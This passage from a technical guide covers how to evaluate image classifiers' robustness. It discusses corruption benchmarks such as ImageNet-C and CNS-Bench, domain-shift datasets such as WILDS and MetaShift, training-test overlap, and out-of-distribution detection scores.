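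MNIST-C, which Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer released in 2019, applies 15 changes to the MNIST digits, including rotation, shear, fog and a zigzag line drawn across the digit. The published set has one fixed strength per change, so it shows which changes lower a classifier's accuracy but not how accuracy falls as a change gets stronger. A graded version requires generating new images at several strengths and rechecking the labels, since a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

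Classifiers have improved greatly on ImageNet-C. The results below are from *DINOv3* (2025), which compares large image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, by training a linear classifier on top of each.

| Encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs (%) | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
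| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 40.0 |

The table in *DINOv3* lists an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 without naming the unit. If the score is the mean corruption error, it means about a fifth of AlexNet's error, or roughly 15% of images misclassified. If it is a plain error rate, 19.6% of images were misclassified. Both would be a large improvement since 2019, when ResNet-50 misclassified about 61%.

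Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C is now too easy. Recent models' scores level off on a version with 16 broad classes but differ widely on LAION-C. On ImageNet-C with all 1,000 classes, the encoders above still differ by 20 points, and DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 differ by 10 despite nearly equal accuracy on clean photographs. The shorter list of classes may therefore partly explain why the scores level off.

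Ordinary image edits still cause problems despite this progress. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large encoders from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of edit, such as compression and changed brightness. They found that the encoders were generally not robust to these edits, which also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them.

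### Continuous changes in CNS-Bench

Simple formulas can add noise to a photograph, but they can't cover a fox in snow or turn it into a pencil sketch. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) makes such changes with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "A picture of a red fox".

Dünkel and colleagues first taught the generator what each class looks like in ImageNet, by learning a new "word" for the class from ImageNet's own photographs. A ResNet-50 then classified 74% of the generated pictures correctly, up from 68% with ordinary prompts. For each class and each change, they next trained a slider, a small set of corrections θ_LoRA to the generator's parameters θ. The parameters in use are

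θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where s is the scale. Training the corrections moves the generator's output from "red fox" towards "red fox in heavy snow". At s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and a larger s adds more snow.

To keep the fox in the same pose, every version starts from the same random noise. The slider also acts only during the last 75% of the steps, because the early steps largely settle the layout and the later ones mostly affect appearance.

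The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). Each picture has six versions, at scales from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The styles are domain changes, but the sliders give them degrees of severity, which collections of paintings and sketches usually lack. Sliders can also be added together, for example to produce a cartoon in snow. Training the 1,400 sliders took about 2,000 hours of GPU time.

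### Removing images that lose their class

A strong slider can change a picture so much that it no longer shows its class. In a human-checked sample of snow and cartoon pictures, 98% still counted as showing their class at scale 1.0, but only 71% did at 2.5. Dünkel and colleagues therefore built a filter from four similarity tests. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with text descriptions of the class, one that mentions the change and one that doesn't. The other two compare the picture with its unchanged version, one using CLIP's image features and the other DINOv2's. The filter discards any picture that fails at least two tests.

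On the hand-labelled pictures, the filter removed 88% of those that had lost their class and 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% and 36%. Many of the good pictures it removed were hard, so ResNet-50's accuracy appeared to fall less than it did on the hand-labelled set.

Dünkel and colleagues kept 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images. They used a picture only if all six of its versions were valid, so each scale has the same number of images. This keeps the comparison between scales fair, but it also removes the pictures that a change damages most easily, so the curves may understate the loss of accuracy.

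In a user study, seven people then checked 300 random images from the finished benchmark, two people per image. They judged 3 of the 300 (1%) to be out of class, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. This rate combines all six scales. With about 50 images per scale, the rate at scale 2.5 would be about 6% if all three out-of-class images came from that scale.

Dünkel and colleagues also found that the intended change was clearly visible in 24% of images at scale 1.0, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. High accuracy at scale 1.0 is weak evidence of robustness because most images at that scale show no obvious change.

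### Rankings and failure points

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. These included convolutional networks (ResNets and ConvNeXts), which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and vision transformers (ViTs), which relate patches across the whole image. They also included VMamba, a state-space model that processes the patches as sequences. The following table shows the accuracy of five classifiers in per cent, averaged over all 14 changes.

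| Classifier | Scale 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt, base | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3, base (a ViT with a newer training recipe) | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| CLIP, large | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2, large | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

The ranking changes with scale. CLIP is last on unchanged pictures, 6 points behind ConvNeXt, but it ties at scale 2.0 and leads by 3 points at 2.5. The effect of scale on the ranking also depends on the type of image change. Under the painting style, an ordinary ViT loses less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale and more at a high one, whereas under the cartoon style the order stays the same throughout. Dünkel and colleagues counted two models as tied if their one-sigma intervals overlapped. A one-sigma interval covers only about 68%, so this is a lenient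 standard for declaring a difference, and some of the smaller ranking changes could be chance.

The ranking of the models depends on the measure. VMamba has the lowest relative corruption error (0.574), followed by DeiT3 (0.610) and ConvNeXt (0.686). This measure counts only the drop from each model's own accuracy on unchanged pictures. ConvNeXt has the lowest plain corruption error (0.359), followed by VMamba (0.371) and DeiT3 (0.396). ConvNeXt also overtakes DeiT3 after a correction for accuracy on unchanged pictures. Differences in that accuracy explain the advantage of larger models in the DeiT3 family.

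Results for self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from unlabeled images, are also mixed. For one size of ViT, DINO and MoCo v3 did better than supervised training on the much larger ImageNet-21k collection, but MAE did slightly worse (0.732 against 0.722 for supervised training, where lower is better). The paper ranks DINO best of the three self-supervised methods. DINO's score is 0.636 in the main table but 0.676 in the supplement, which would put it just behind MoCo v3 at 0.669.

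A continuous scale also reveals where each picture first defeats a classifier. Dünkel and colleagues define this failure point as

s_fail = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c},

the smallest scale at which the answer f(X(s)) differs from the class c. In heavy snow the number of failures grows gradually, but in the cartoon style most of them occur around scale 1.5. Under the painting style, ConvNeXt's failures jump at 1.5 while DeiT3's build up slowly. With steps of 0.5, a first failure recorded at 1.5 could have happened anywhere above 1.0.

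The cartoon result may partly reflect classifiers switching to ImageNet's "comic book" class, as Dünkel and colleagues suggest. The benchmark's labels make that answer wrong, though it is understandable for a cartoon. Evaluators should therefore check which wrong answers a classifier gives before treating a sudden jump in failures as a loss of recognition.

### Unequal levels

The mean corruption error divides a classifier's errors by AlexNet's, but this cannot make a given severity level, such as level 3, equally hard across corruptions for every classifier. AlexNet's average error over the five levels of ImageNet-C is 82.0% for defocus blur and 81.9% for fog, so the two look equally hard, but ResNet-50's errors work out to about 61% for blur and 54% for fog.

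Newer corruption sets have the same problem. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small vision transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, at severity 5. DeiT-S averages 42.2% across the 12 corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC but scores only 15.5% on images with bit errors. On another set, ImageNet-C̄, the ranking of the two models reverses between two kinds of noise at the same nominal severity. DeiT-S leads ViT-S by 6.0 points under brownish noise but trails it by 2.7 under blue noise.

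Raising a slider's scale doesn't always strengthen the intended change. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to measure how strongly each picture showed the change, and the measure rose in only 73% of the steps from one scale to the next.

The remedy is to calibrate the levels against human accuracy. For each change, the evaluator has people classify images at many settings, then picks the settings at which they get, say, 95%, 85% and 70% right. Blur and fog at their 85% settings are then equally hard for people, though not necessarily for classifiers.

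Calibrating against a classifier takes less effort but can bias the test against that classifier. Li and colleagues set their top level where either people or one transformer, ViT-B, fell to chance, so the levels partly reflect ViT-B's weaknesses. An evaluator who has to calibrate with classifiers should use several different kinds and leave them out of the ranking. Without calibration, an evaluator can still safely compare classifiers on the same change at the same setting.

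### Training images that resemble the test

Developers often use data augmentation, which means training a classifier on altered copies of their pictures. Modas (2022) explains in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that the classifier becomes less sensitive to the alterations it has trained on, but that training with rotations of up to 10 degrees may not prepare it for larger ones. If the training alterations resemble the test corruptions, a good score reflects practice on those corruptions and may not indicate how well the classifier handles others. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that some augmentations had worked well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions.

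Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask any researcher who does to disclose it. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. But uniform noise is fairly similar to Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, so a developer can follow the rule and still benefit from training on something close to the test.

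Web-scale training makes the rule hard to apply, because nobody chose which corruptions the training images contain. Li and colleagues searched the LAION web collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They measured how far apart the image collections were with FID, which compares the statistics of image features. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C, whose six distortions they designed to be rare on the web. Web-trained encoders may therefore have low ImageNet-C errors partly because they saw similar corruptions in training.

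But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because on LAION-C the best models matched or beat the best human observers under most conditions. People still did better than every model on the strongest vertical-line distortion.

To check whether the training augmentations overlap with the test corruptions, the evaluator lists every augmentation and its strength next to the corruptions, then tests on changes unlike anything on the list. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are of limited use here because Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur and speckle noise resembles shot noise. The corruptions in LAION-C and in ImageNet-C̄, which Mintun and colleagues created, differ more from the standard ImageNet-C corruptions. If the developer can retrain the classifier, the most direct check is to do so without the suspect augmentation and see which gains disappear.

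Overlap between the image changes used in training and testing is harmless if the evaluator only wants to know how accurate a system is under a change that is certain to occur. For example, a scale that identifies fruit with a camera and will be used in steam should be trained on foggy pictures. Its accuracy on foggy test pictures is then a fair estimate of its accuracy in steam, provided that the test fog looks like the real thing, but not of its accuracy with a scratched lens.

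### Generated images and photographs

Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data can add other changes to generated images along with the intended one, so when a classifier fails on images with added snow, the cause may be one of those other changes.

At scale 0, where no slider is active, CNS-Bench's generated pictures are easier to classify than real photographs. ResNet-18 scores 71.5% on ImageNet's validation photographs and ResNet-101 scores 81.3%, but both score 90% on the generated pictures, so the nearly 10-point difference between the two networks disappears. The choice of 100 classes partly explains the higher scores. With ResNet-50, Dünkel and colleagues found that these classes inflated the starting accuracy, although the drops under snow and cartoon style were similar to those for all 1,000 classes. The drops in CNS-Bench are therefore more trustworthy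 than the accuracies.

The filter may also favour some classifiers. Dünkel and colleagues excluded ImageNet-trained models from it to avoid such a bias, but it relies on CLIP and DINOv2, and they also tested classifiers from both families. The filter is more likely to remove pictures that these two networks no longer associate with their class, which may be one reason CLIP and DINOv2 lose so little accuracy. Repeating the comparison on pictures filtered only by people would show how much of their lead remains.

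The strongest check uses real photographs of the same change. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of photographs in ten categories, and tested it on both real and generated bad weather. On generated weather, accuracy stayed around 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. On real photographs, it was 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog, below the generated results even at the highest scales. The researchers attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, such as noise and poor image quality. However, the gap would also appear if the generated weather were too easy. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would need clear-weather photographs of equally poor quality. The fog figure also comes from only 24 photographs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 19 points either way.

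## Testing changes of domain: style, place and source

An evaluator can set the strength of added noise exactly, but not the size of a change from one shop to another or from photographs to paintings, because many properties of the images change at once and nobody controls them. The sliders in CNS-Bench cover only styles and weather that a generator can produce. For other domains, the evaluator has to measure the distance between two collections of images or rank the domains by judgement.

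For the fruit scale, a ranking by judgement might run from a second shop with the same scale, to a shop with a different camera, to drawings in a fruit catalogue. This ranking orders the domains but doesn't measure the distances between them, so it can't be used to calculate a meaningful slope. People should also rank the domains before they see any accuracies, because if they put the domains with the lowest accuracy last, accuracy will fall along the ranking by construction.

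### The standard test sets

The best-known tests of domain change use images of ImageNet's classes from sources other than ImageNet. The descriptions below follow *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which both still use such test sets.

| Test set | What changes | Images and classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected independently by a similar procedure | The same 1,000 classes |
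| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings replace photographs | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
| ObjectNet | Unusual camera angles, poses and backgrounds | 50,000 images, 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet |

None of these sets isolates a single property. Dünkel and colleagues point out that ImageNet-R also contains heavy changes of shape and perspective, so a drop in accuracy on it reflects more than style. Many papers also test on ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and this selection distorts the results. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, Taori and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

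Accuracies on two test sets are comparable only if the lists of classes match. Choosing among 1,000 labels is harder than choosing among 200, and the 200 classes may be easier or harder than average. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) avoids both problems by comparing ImageNet-R with ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes and allowing only those 200 answers on both sets.

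*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications, four of them for image classification. Each dataset records where every example came from.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Measure | Comparison score | Score on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name one of 182 animal species | 323 wildlife cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour tissue | 5 hospitals | Accuracy, % | 93.2 | 70.3 |
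| RxRx1 | Identify one of 1,139 genetic treatments of cells | 51 laboratory batches | Accuracy, % | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| FMoW | Name one of 62 land uses in satellite images | Years and world regions | Accuracy in the worst region, % | 48.6 | 32.3 |

For each species, F1 combines the share of its pictures that the classifier labels correctly with the share of pictures labeled as that species that actually show it. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. To get comparison scores for iWildCam and Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues tested on new images from the training domains. For RxRx1 and FMoW, they added images from the new domains to the training set and tested on those domains.

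Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which standard models lose a lot of accuracy. They left out others with real shifts but no appreciable loss, including one for recognising objects in images taken from cars in different locations. WILDS therefore can't show how often a new domain appreciably reduces accuracy. Its results also vary between training runs. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated runs, so a 5-point lead from one run of each method could easily be due to chance.

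### Corruption tests as a guide to natural shifts

Testing a classifier on added noise is much easier than testing it on images from a new hospital, but results on one may not predict results on the other. In 2020, Taori and colleagues examined this by evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Among models with special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (accuracy above what in-distribution accuracy predicts) had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

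Results on some single corruptions, such as changed brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new datasets better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. Larger and more varied training data helped most consistently, though only slightly on ImageNet-V2, where it cut the drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points in the best case.

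Results on ImageNet-R were more encouraging. Training with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its counterpart without adversarial training. Training on synthetic changes can evidently help with a change of style, even if it does little for newly collected photographs.

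Recent evidence is limited but points the same way. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares ways of training vision transformers and finds that they rank differently on natural shifts than on ImageNet-C. That finding rests on one training run for each of two methods, and the paper does not resolve the disagreement. Rankings also differ between the natural test sets. In all three runs, fine-tuning beat distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, by 2.5 to 3.8 points on ImageNet-A but lost to it on ImageNet-R.

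More realistic synthetic images may transfer better to real shifts. When Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of their generated images and ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on shifted real images rose without a significant loss on ImageNet. Still, neither a corruption test nor a test on a different natural shift can replace a test on the new domain itself.

### MetaShift

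In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) grade domain changes by the surroundings in which an object appears. They start from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs, each with a list of the objects in it. For every class, they form subsets such as "dog with shelf" and "dog with boat", and drop those with too few images, for example fewer than 25. This leaves 12,868 subsets across 410 classes.

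The distance between two subsets X and Y of the same class starts from the photographs they share:

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|).

If 40 cat pictures show a sink, 30 show a tap and 24 show both, the overlap is 24/30, or 0.8. Liang and Zou link the subsets in a graph, weight each link by its overlap and remove weak links, such as those below 0.1. They then give each subset i a position x_i by minimising

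Σ A_ij · ‖x_i − x_j‖²,

where A_ij is the weight of the link between i and j. Further conditions centre the positions and keep them from collapsing into one point. Subsets with strong links end up close together, and the distance d is the straight line between two positions. Two subsets without a single photograph in common can still be close if both overlap with a third.

In the cat-or-dog task, every test picture shows a dog with a shelf. The training set always has 400 pictures, and its cats appear with sofas or beds. Only the surroundings of the training dogs vary. Liang and Zou repeated the experiment with eight more animals. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with standard training.

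| Training dogs appear with | d | Accuracy, two classes (%) | Accuracy, ten classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4 | 76.2 |
| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| Benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7 | 44.8 |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

At d = 1.43, the classifier recognised 31 of the 129 dogs (24%) and labelled the other 98 as cats. Guessing at random would get about half of the dogs right. The 95% interval is roughly 17% to 31%, so the error is systematic. The classifier probably learned to associate furniture with cats, since the cats in the training images all appeared with furniture and the dogs appeared with boats and surfboards.

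However, a test set containing only dogs can't prove this explanation, because a classifier that always answered "cat" would score 0% and one that always answered "dog" would score 100%. New pictures of dogs in boats would help. If the classifier recognised those dogs, the surroundings probably caused the errors, but if it called them cats too, it would have a general bias towards "cat". The evaluator should also add an equal number of pictures of cats with shelves, so that guessing and both constant answers score 50%.

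The distance d ranks the training sets well within this task, but similar distances can go with very different scores in different tasks. At distances of 1.42 to 1.44, standard training scored 24.0% on dogs, 70.2% on trucks and 72.9% on horses. Liang and Zou compute d from a separate graph for each class, so it ignores the competing class. A dog with a shelf may be hard to classify partly because its surroundings resemble those of the training cats, and a distance between two sets of dogs can't capture that resemblance.

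Distance also affects which training method scores best. Standard training scored highest at the smallest distance in all four two-class tasks. At d = 1.43 in the cat-or-dog task, four methods designed for domain shifts all beat it, with scores from 26.4% to 34.1%, but none was consistently best across tasks.

Researchers can also use MetaShift to grade a shift by changing the mixture of domains. In a second experiment, most cats in the training set were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. Liang and Zou varied the share of exceptions while keeping the training set at 1,700 pictures. As this share fell from 12% to 6% and then 1%, average accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 84.0% to 82.3% and then 75.9%. Accuracy on the worst group, such as indoor dogs, fell further, from 71.5% to 70.1% and then 56.2%. Unlike d, a percentage means the same thing in every task, although its effect still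 depends on the classes.

### Control+Shift

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, generate both the training images and the test images, which lets them set the shift in advance. Their generator turns a code, a list of random numbers, into a picture, and the same code always produces the same picture. A picture the size of CIFAR-10's needs 3,072 numbers. Codes from one region of the space of possible codes produce the training images, and codes from another region produce the shifted test images. Friedman and Chowers built versions that resemble CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, with three kinds of shift:

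- Overlap: the training codes come from one half of a sphere, and the test half is rotated by a chosen angle.
- Extend: the test codes cover the training half of the sphere and a growing area beyond its edge.
- Truncation: the training codes lie near the centre of the space, and the test codes spread farther out.

They define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

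I = 1 − |S_train ∩ S_test| / |S_test|.

If codes filled each half of the sphere evenly, a rotation by θ degrees would give I = θ/180, or 0.5 at 90 degrees. The actual recipe places each code halfway between a random direction and a fixed target. With thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the target, so almost every code is about 45 degrees from it. The old and new codes therefore separate much faster than the formula predicts. The angle ranks the shifts but doesn't reliably estimate how many test images are new.

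For the images themselves, Friedman and Chowers use the nearest-neighbour distance. For each of M shifted images x, they find the closest training image y and average the distances:

D = (1/M) · Σ_x min_y d(x, y).

They then plot the change in accuracy against D, fit a straight line, and call its slope the robustness slope. It measures the change in accuracy per unit of distance rather than per severity level. On the CIFAR-10 versions, accuracy fell mostly linearly with distance, even though the shifted pictures looked much like the training pictures. The paper graphs the slopes but doesn't list their values, so its findings are about which slopes are steeper.

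Data augmentation made the slope flatter for every network tested on the extend shift and also raised accuracy on unshifted images. The networks still lost around 10% on shifted images compared with unshifted ones.

Doubling the number of training images from the same region left the robustness of ResNet20, a small convolutional network, almost unchanged. Training on codes from the whole space removed the loss completely, but the test images were then no longer outside the training range. This shows that the network can learn the shifted images, but not that it can handle images unlike its training data. Taori and colleagues similarly found that training on between half and a thirty-second of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. More images seem to help mainly when they widen the range of the training data.

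Friedman and Chowers also compared a support vector machine, MLP-Mixer, a vision transformer and ResNet20, and found that models with stronger built-in assumptions about images were more robust. Convolutional networks tended to be the most robust. The training sets were only as large as CIFAR-10's, which puts transformers at a disadvantage. The ranking may therefore not apply to networks trained on hundreds of millions of images.

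An evaluator can use the same distance on real photographs. D shrinks as the training set grows, because each test image has more possible neighbours, so slopes are comparable only if D is computed from the same training images. The choice of d(x, y) also matters, because two pictures can differ greatly in their pixels and show nearly the same object, as Friedman and Chowers note. Distances between the features of a network outside the comparison would probably track meaningful changes better than pixel distances. The distance from ordinary ID test images to the training set is the natural zero point.

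### Other differences between domains

Accuracy may drop in a new domain because the task is harder there, rather than because the images look different. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding ears of wheat in photographs of fields. The ears are harder to tell apart in densely planted fields, even for a model trained only on such fields. To check for this, researchers can train a second model with some of the training images replaced by images from the new domain, keeping the total the same, and test both models on the same held-out images from that domain.

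On RxRx1, this raised accuracy on the new batches from 29.9% to 39.8%. The 9.9-point difference measures the effect of not having seen those batches, and the remaining errors reflect the difficulty of the task. The 22.9-point gap on Camelyon17 has no such control, because it compares scores on different hospitals. Koh and colleagues accept such comparisons where many domains are split at random, as with the 323 cameras, but five hospitals are too few to assume equal difficulty.

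Class frequencies may change as well. Suppose the fruit scale recognises 98% of bananas and 80% of apples. If 70% of the factory's test pictures show bananas and the rest show apples, accuracy is 92.6%. In a shop where only 30% are bananas, it is 85.4%, a drop of 7.2 points with no change in how any fruit looks. The check is to measure accuracy A_y separately for each class y in the old domain and weight it by the new domain's class frequencies q(y):

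A_expected = Σ_y q(y) · A_y.

Only the difference between A_expected and the accuracy in the new domain can have a cause other than class frequencies. This matters for iWildCam, where different cameras record different animals. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, but class frequencies still affect it because the share of "leopard" predictions that are correct depends on how common leopards are. The Camelyon17 test avoids this problem by using equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

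Differences in labelling may also cause some of the drop. One shop may file nectarines under "peach" while another treats that as an error. To check, the same people should label random samples from both domains without seeing the existing labels or knowing which domain each image came from. If they agree with the existing labels on 97% of one sample and 90% of the other, up to about 7 points of the drop could come from the labels. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, which makes labelling an unlikely cause of the models' drop. They also cite a review by Borji that found possible label problems in ObjectNet, although a substantial drop remained after he accounted for them.

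Image quality can change along with the content, even in generated data. At the strongest truncation setting, the ImageNet-like pictures in Control+Shift had such severe artefacts that Friedman and Chowers usually left them out. To check for this problem in real photographs, the evaluator can degrade the old domain's pictures to match the new domain's resolution, compression and blur, then test again. If accuracy falls most of the way to the new domain's level, poor image quality is the likely cause, and a better camera may help more than retraining.

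### Domains already in the training data

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test a new domain only if the classifier wasn't trained on paintings and sketches. This was nearly true of models trained on ImageNet. Models trained on web collections were trained on many of both, and Li and colleagues note that the older test sets have become less challenging for them.

One possible problem is that the training set contains near-copies of test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) measured their effect by retraining CLIP on a LAION collection after removing images highly similar to the test images. Accuracy fell by 10.8% of its original value on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.8% on ImageNet-R. The paper concluded that near-copies do not play a key role in CLIP's performance.

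But removing copies of particular sketches leaves all the other sketches in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions such as drawings and paintings. Using a strict threshold, they found that at least 7.9% of 200 million LAION images, or about 16 million, were renditions. After near-copies were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

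They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the original test sets. The natural group includes ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, and the rendition group includes ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
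| Random LAION images | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Without renditions in training, CLIP loses nearly half of its accuracy on them and almost none on natural images. The strict filter also removed many borderline images, but that is unlikely to be the main cause, because adding only clear renditions restores the accuracy (middle row). The test sets also contained some images from the wrong domain. After Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed these, the model trained on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions, and the one trained on random images scored 39.6%. The relative loss was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, which supports but doesn't prove their view that it also applies to much larger collections.

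*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that CLIP handles an unseen domain better after training on a wider variety of other domains, although it still does worse than a model that has seen similar images. Sketches and clip art were each the most useful addition for recognising the other, so sketches are only partly new to a classifier trained on clip art.

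*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R for models trained on industry-scale data. Such scores are good evidence that a model recognises drawings, but they show generalisation to a new style only if drawings were rare or absent in training. An evaluator with access to the training images should search them for near-copies of the test images, then label a random sample of the training images by domain to estimate how many come from the test domain. A domain classifier can extend the estimate to the whole collection. If the developer keeps the training data secret, the evaluator can still take new photographs where the system will be used. These can't be copies of training images, though the training set may contain very similar ones.

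## Testing images of new classes, from near to far

Customers will eventually put items on the fruit scale that aren't on its list, such as a mango or a set of car keys. A test with new-class images measures how often the system flags such images instead of naming a fruit.

### Running the test

The evaluator first lists the known classes, and must decide what counts as new before anyone sees the results. For example, if a shop sells nectarines at the price of peaches, it may accept a scale that labels them "peach", and nectarines then don't belong in the test.

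The next step is to collect a near set, such as quinces, mangoes and persimmons, and a far set, such as keys, gloves and an empty tray. Both should use the same camera and lighting as the ordinary test pictures, so that a detector can't succeed just by noticing a change in lighting. The new classes must also be absent from the training data, including any larger collection used to pretrain the network.

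Many detectors have adjustable settings. The evaluator should tune them on a third group of new classes that does not appear in the test, and set the rejection threshold on ID images alone.

The evaluator then reports AUROC and FPR95 separately for each set, along with ID accuracy. A pooled AUROC is an average weighted by the number of new-class images, so the larger set dominates it. With 500 near images at an AUROC of 70% and 4,500 far images at 99%, the pooled figure is 96.1%, which hides the failure on quinces and mangoes. Pictures of one class also resemble each other, so 10,000 pictures of 20 new fruits are much weaker evidence than 10,000 pictures of 2,000 new fruits. To get a valid confidence interval, the evaluator resamples whole classes instead of single pictures.

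### Two rejection scores

The simplest rejection score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A classifier's last layer gives each class k a number z_k, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Each image gets a score of 1 − max p_k for how unusual it is. Suppose a scale's classifier is trained only on apples, pears and bananas. An apple with logits of 6, 2 and 1 gets a top probability of 97.6%, and a mango with logits of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.5 gets 52.8%. With a threshold of 70% on the top probability, the classifier would accept the apple and reject the mango.

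The probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so none can go to "none of these". A classifier can therefore give a high probability to "pear" for a picture of a quince that looks far more like a pear than like any other known class. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports an extreme case. Viceroy butterflies closely resemble monarchs, but only monarchs are an ImageNet class. All 525 classifiers in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

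Distance-based scores use the network's features, the list of numbers h(x) that it computes for an image x just before the last layer. The K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector compares these with the features of the training images:

u(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x_K)‖,

where x_K is the K-th closest training image. A mango that lies far from all the training fruit gets a high score even if "apple" clearly beats the other labels. Using, say, the 50th neighbour instead of the first keeps one odd training picture from making mangoes look familiar. But a quince whose features fall among those of the pears will pass this test too.

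### The OpenOOD sets

Researchers mostly use ready-made sets, and OpenOOD provides the common ones.

| Known classes | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 different classes, and TinyImageNet contains small versions of ImageNet photographs. SVHN shows house numbers, and Places365 shows scenes such as kitchens and beaches. SSB-Hard takes classes similar to ImageNet's from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The iNaturalist images show living things, and OpenImage-O contains varied web photographs.

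*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses the same ImageNet sets and adds two groups. The extreme group contains MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothes. The synthetic group contains artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

OpenOOD chose its near and far groups for ImageNet by detector scores instead of content, so a near AUROC of 75% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet doesn't mean that the new classes are equally similar to the training classes.

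### Known objects in new-class images

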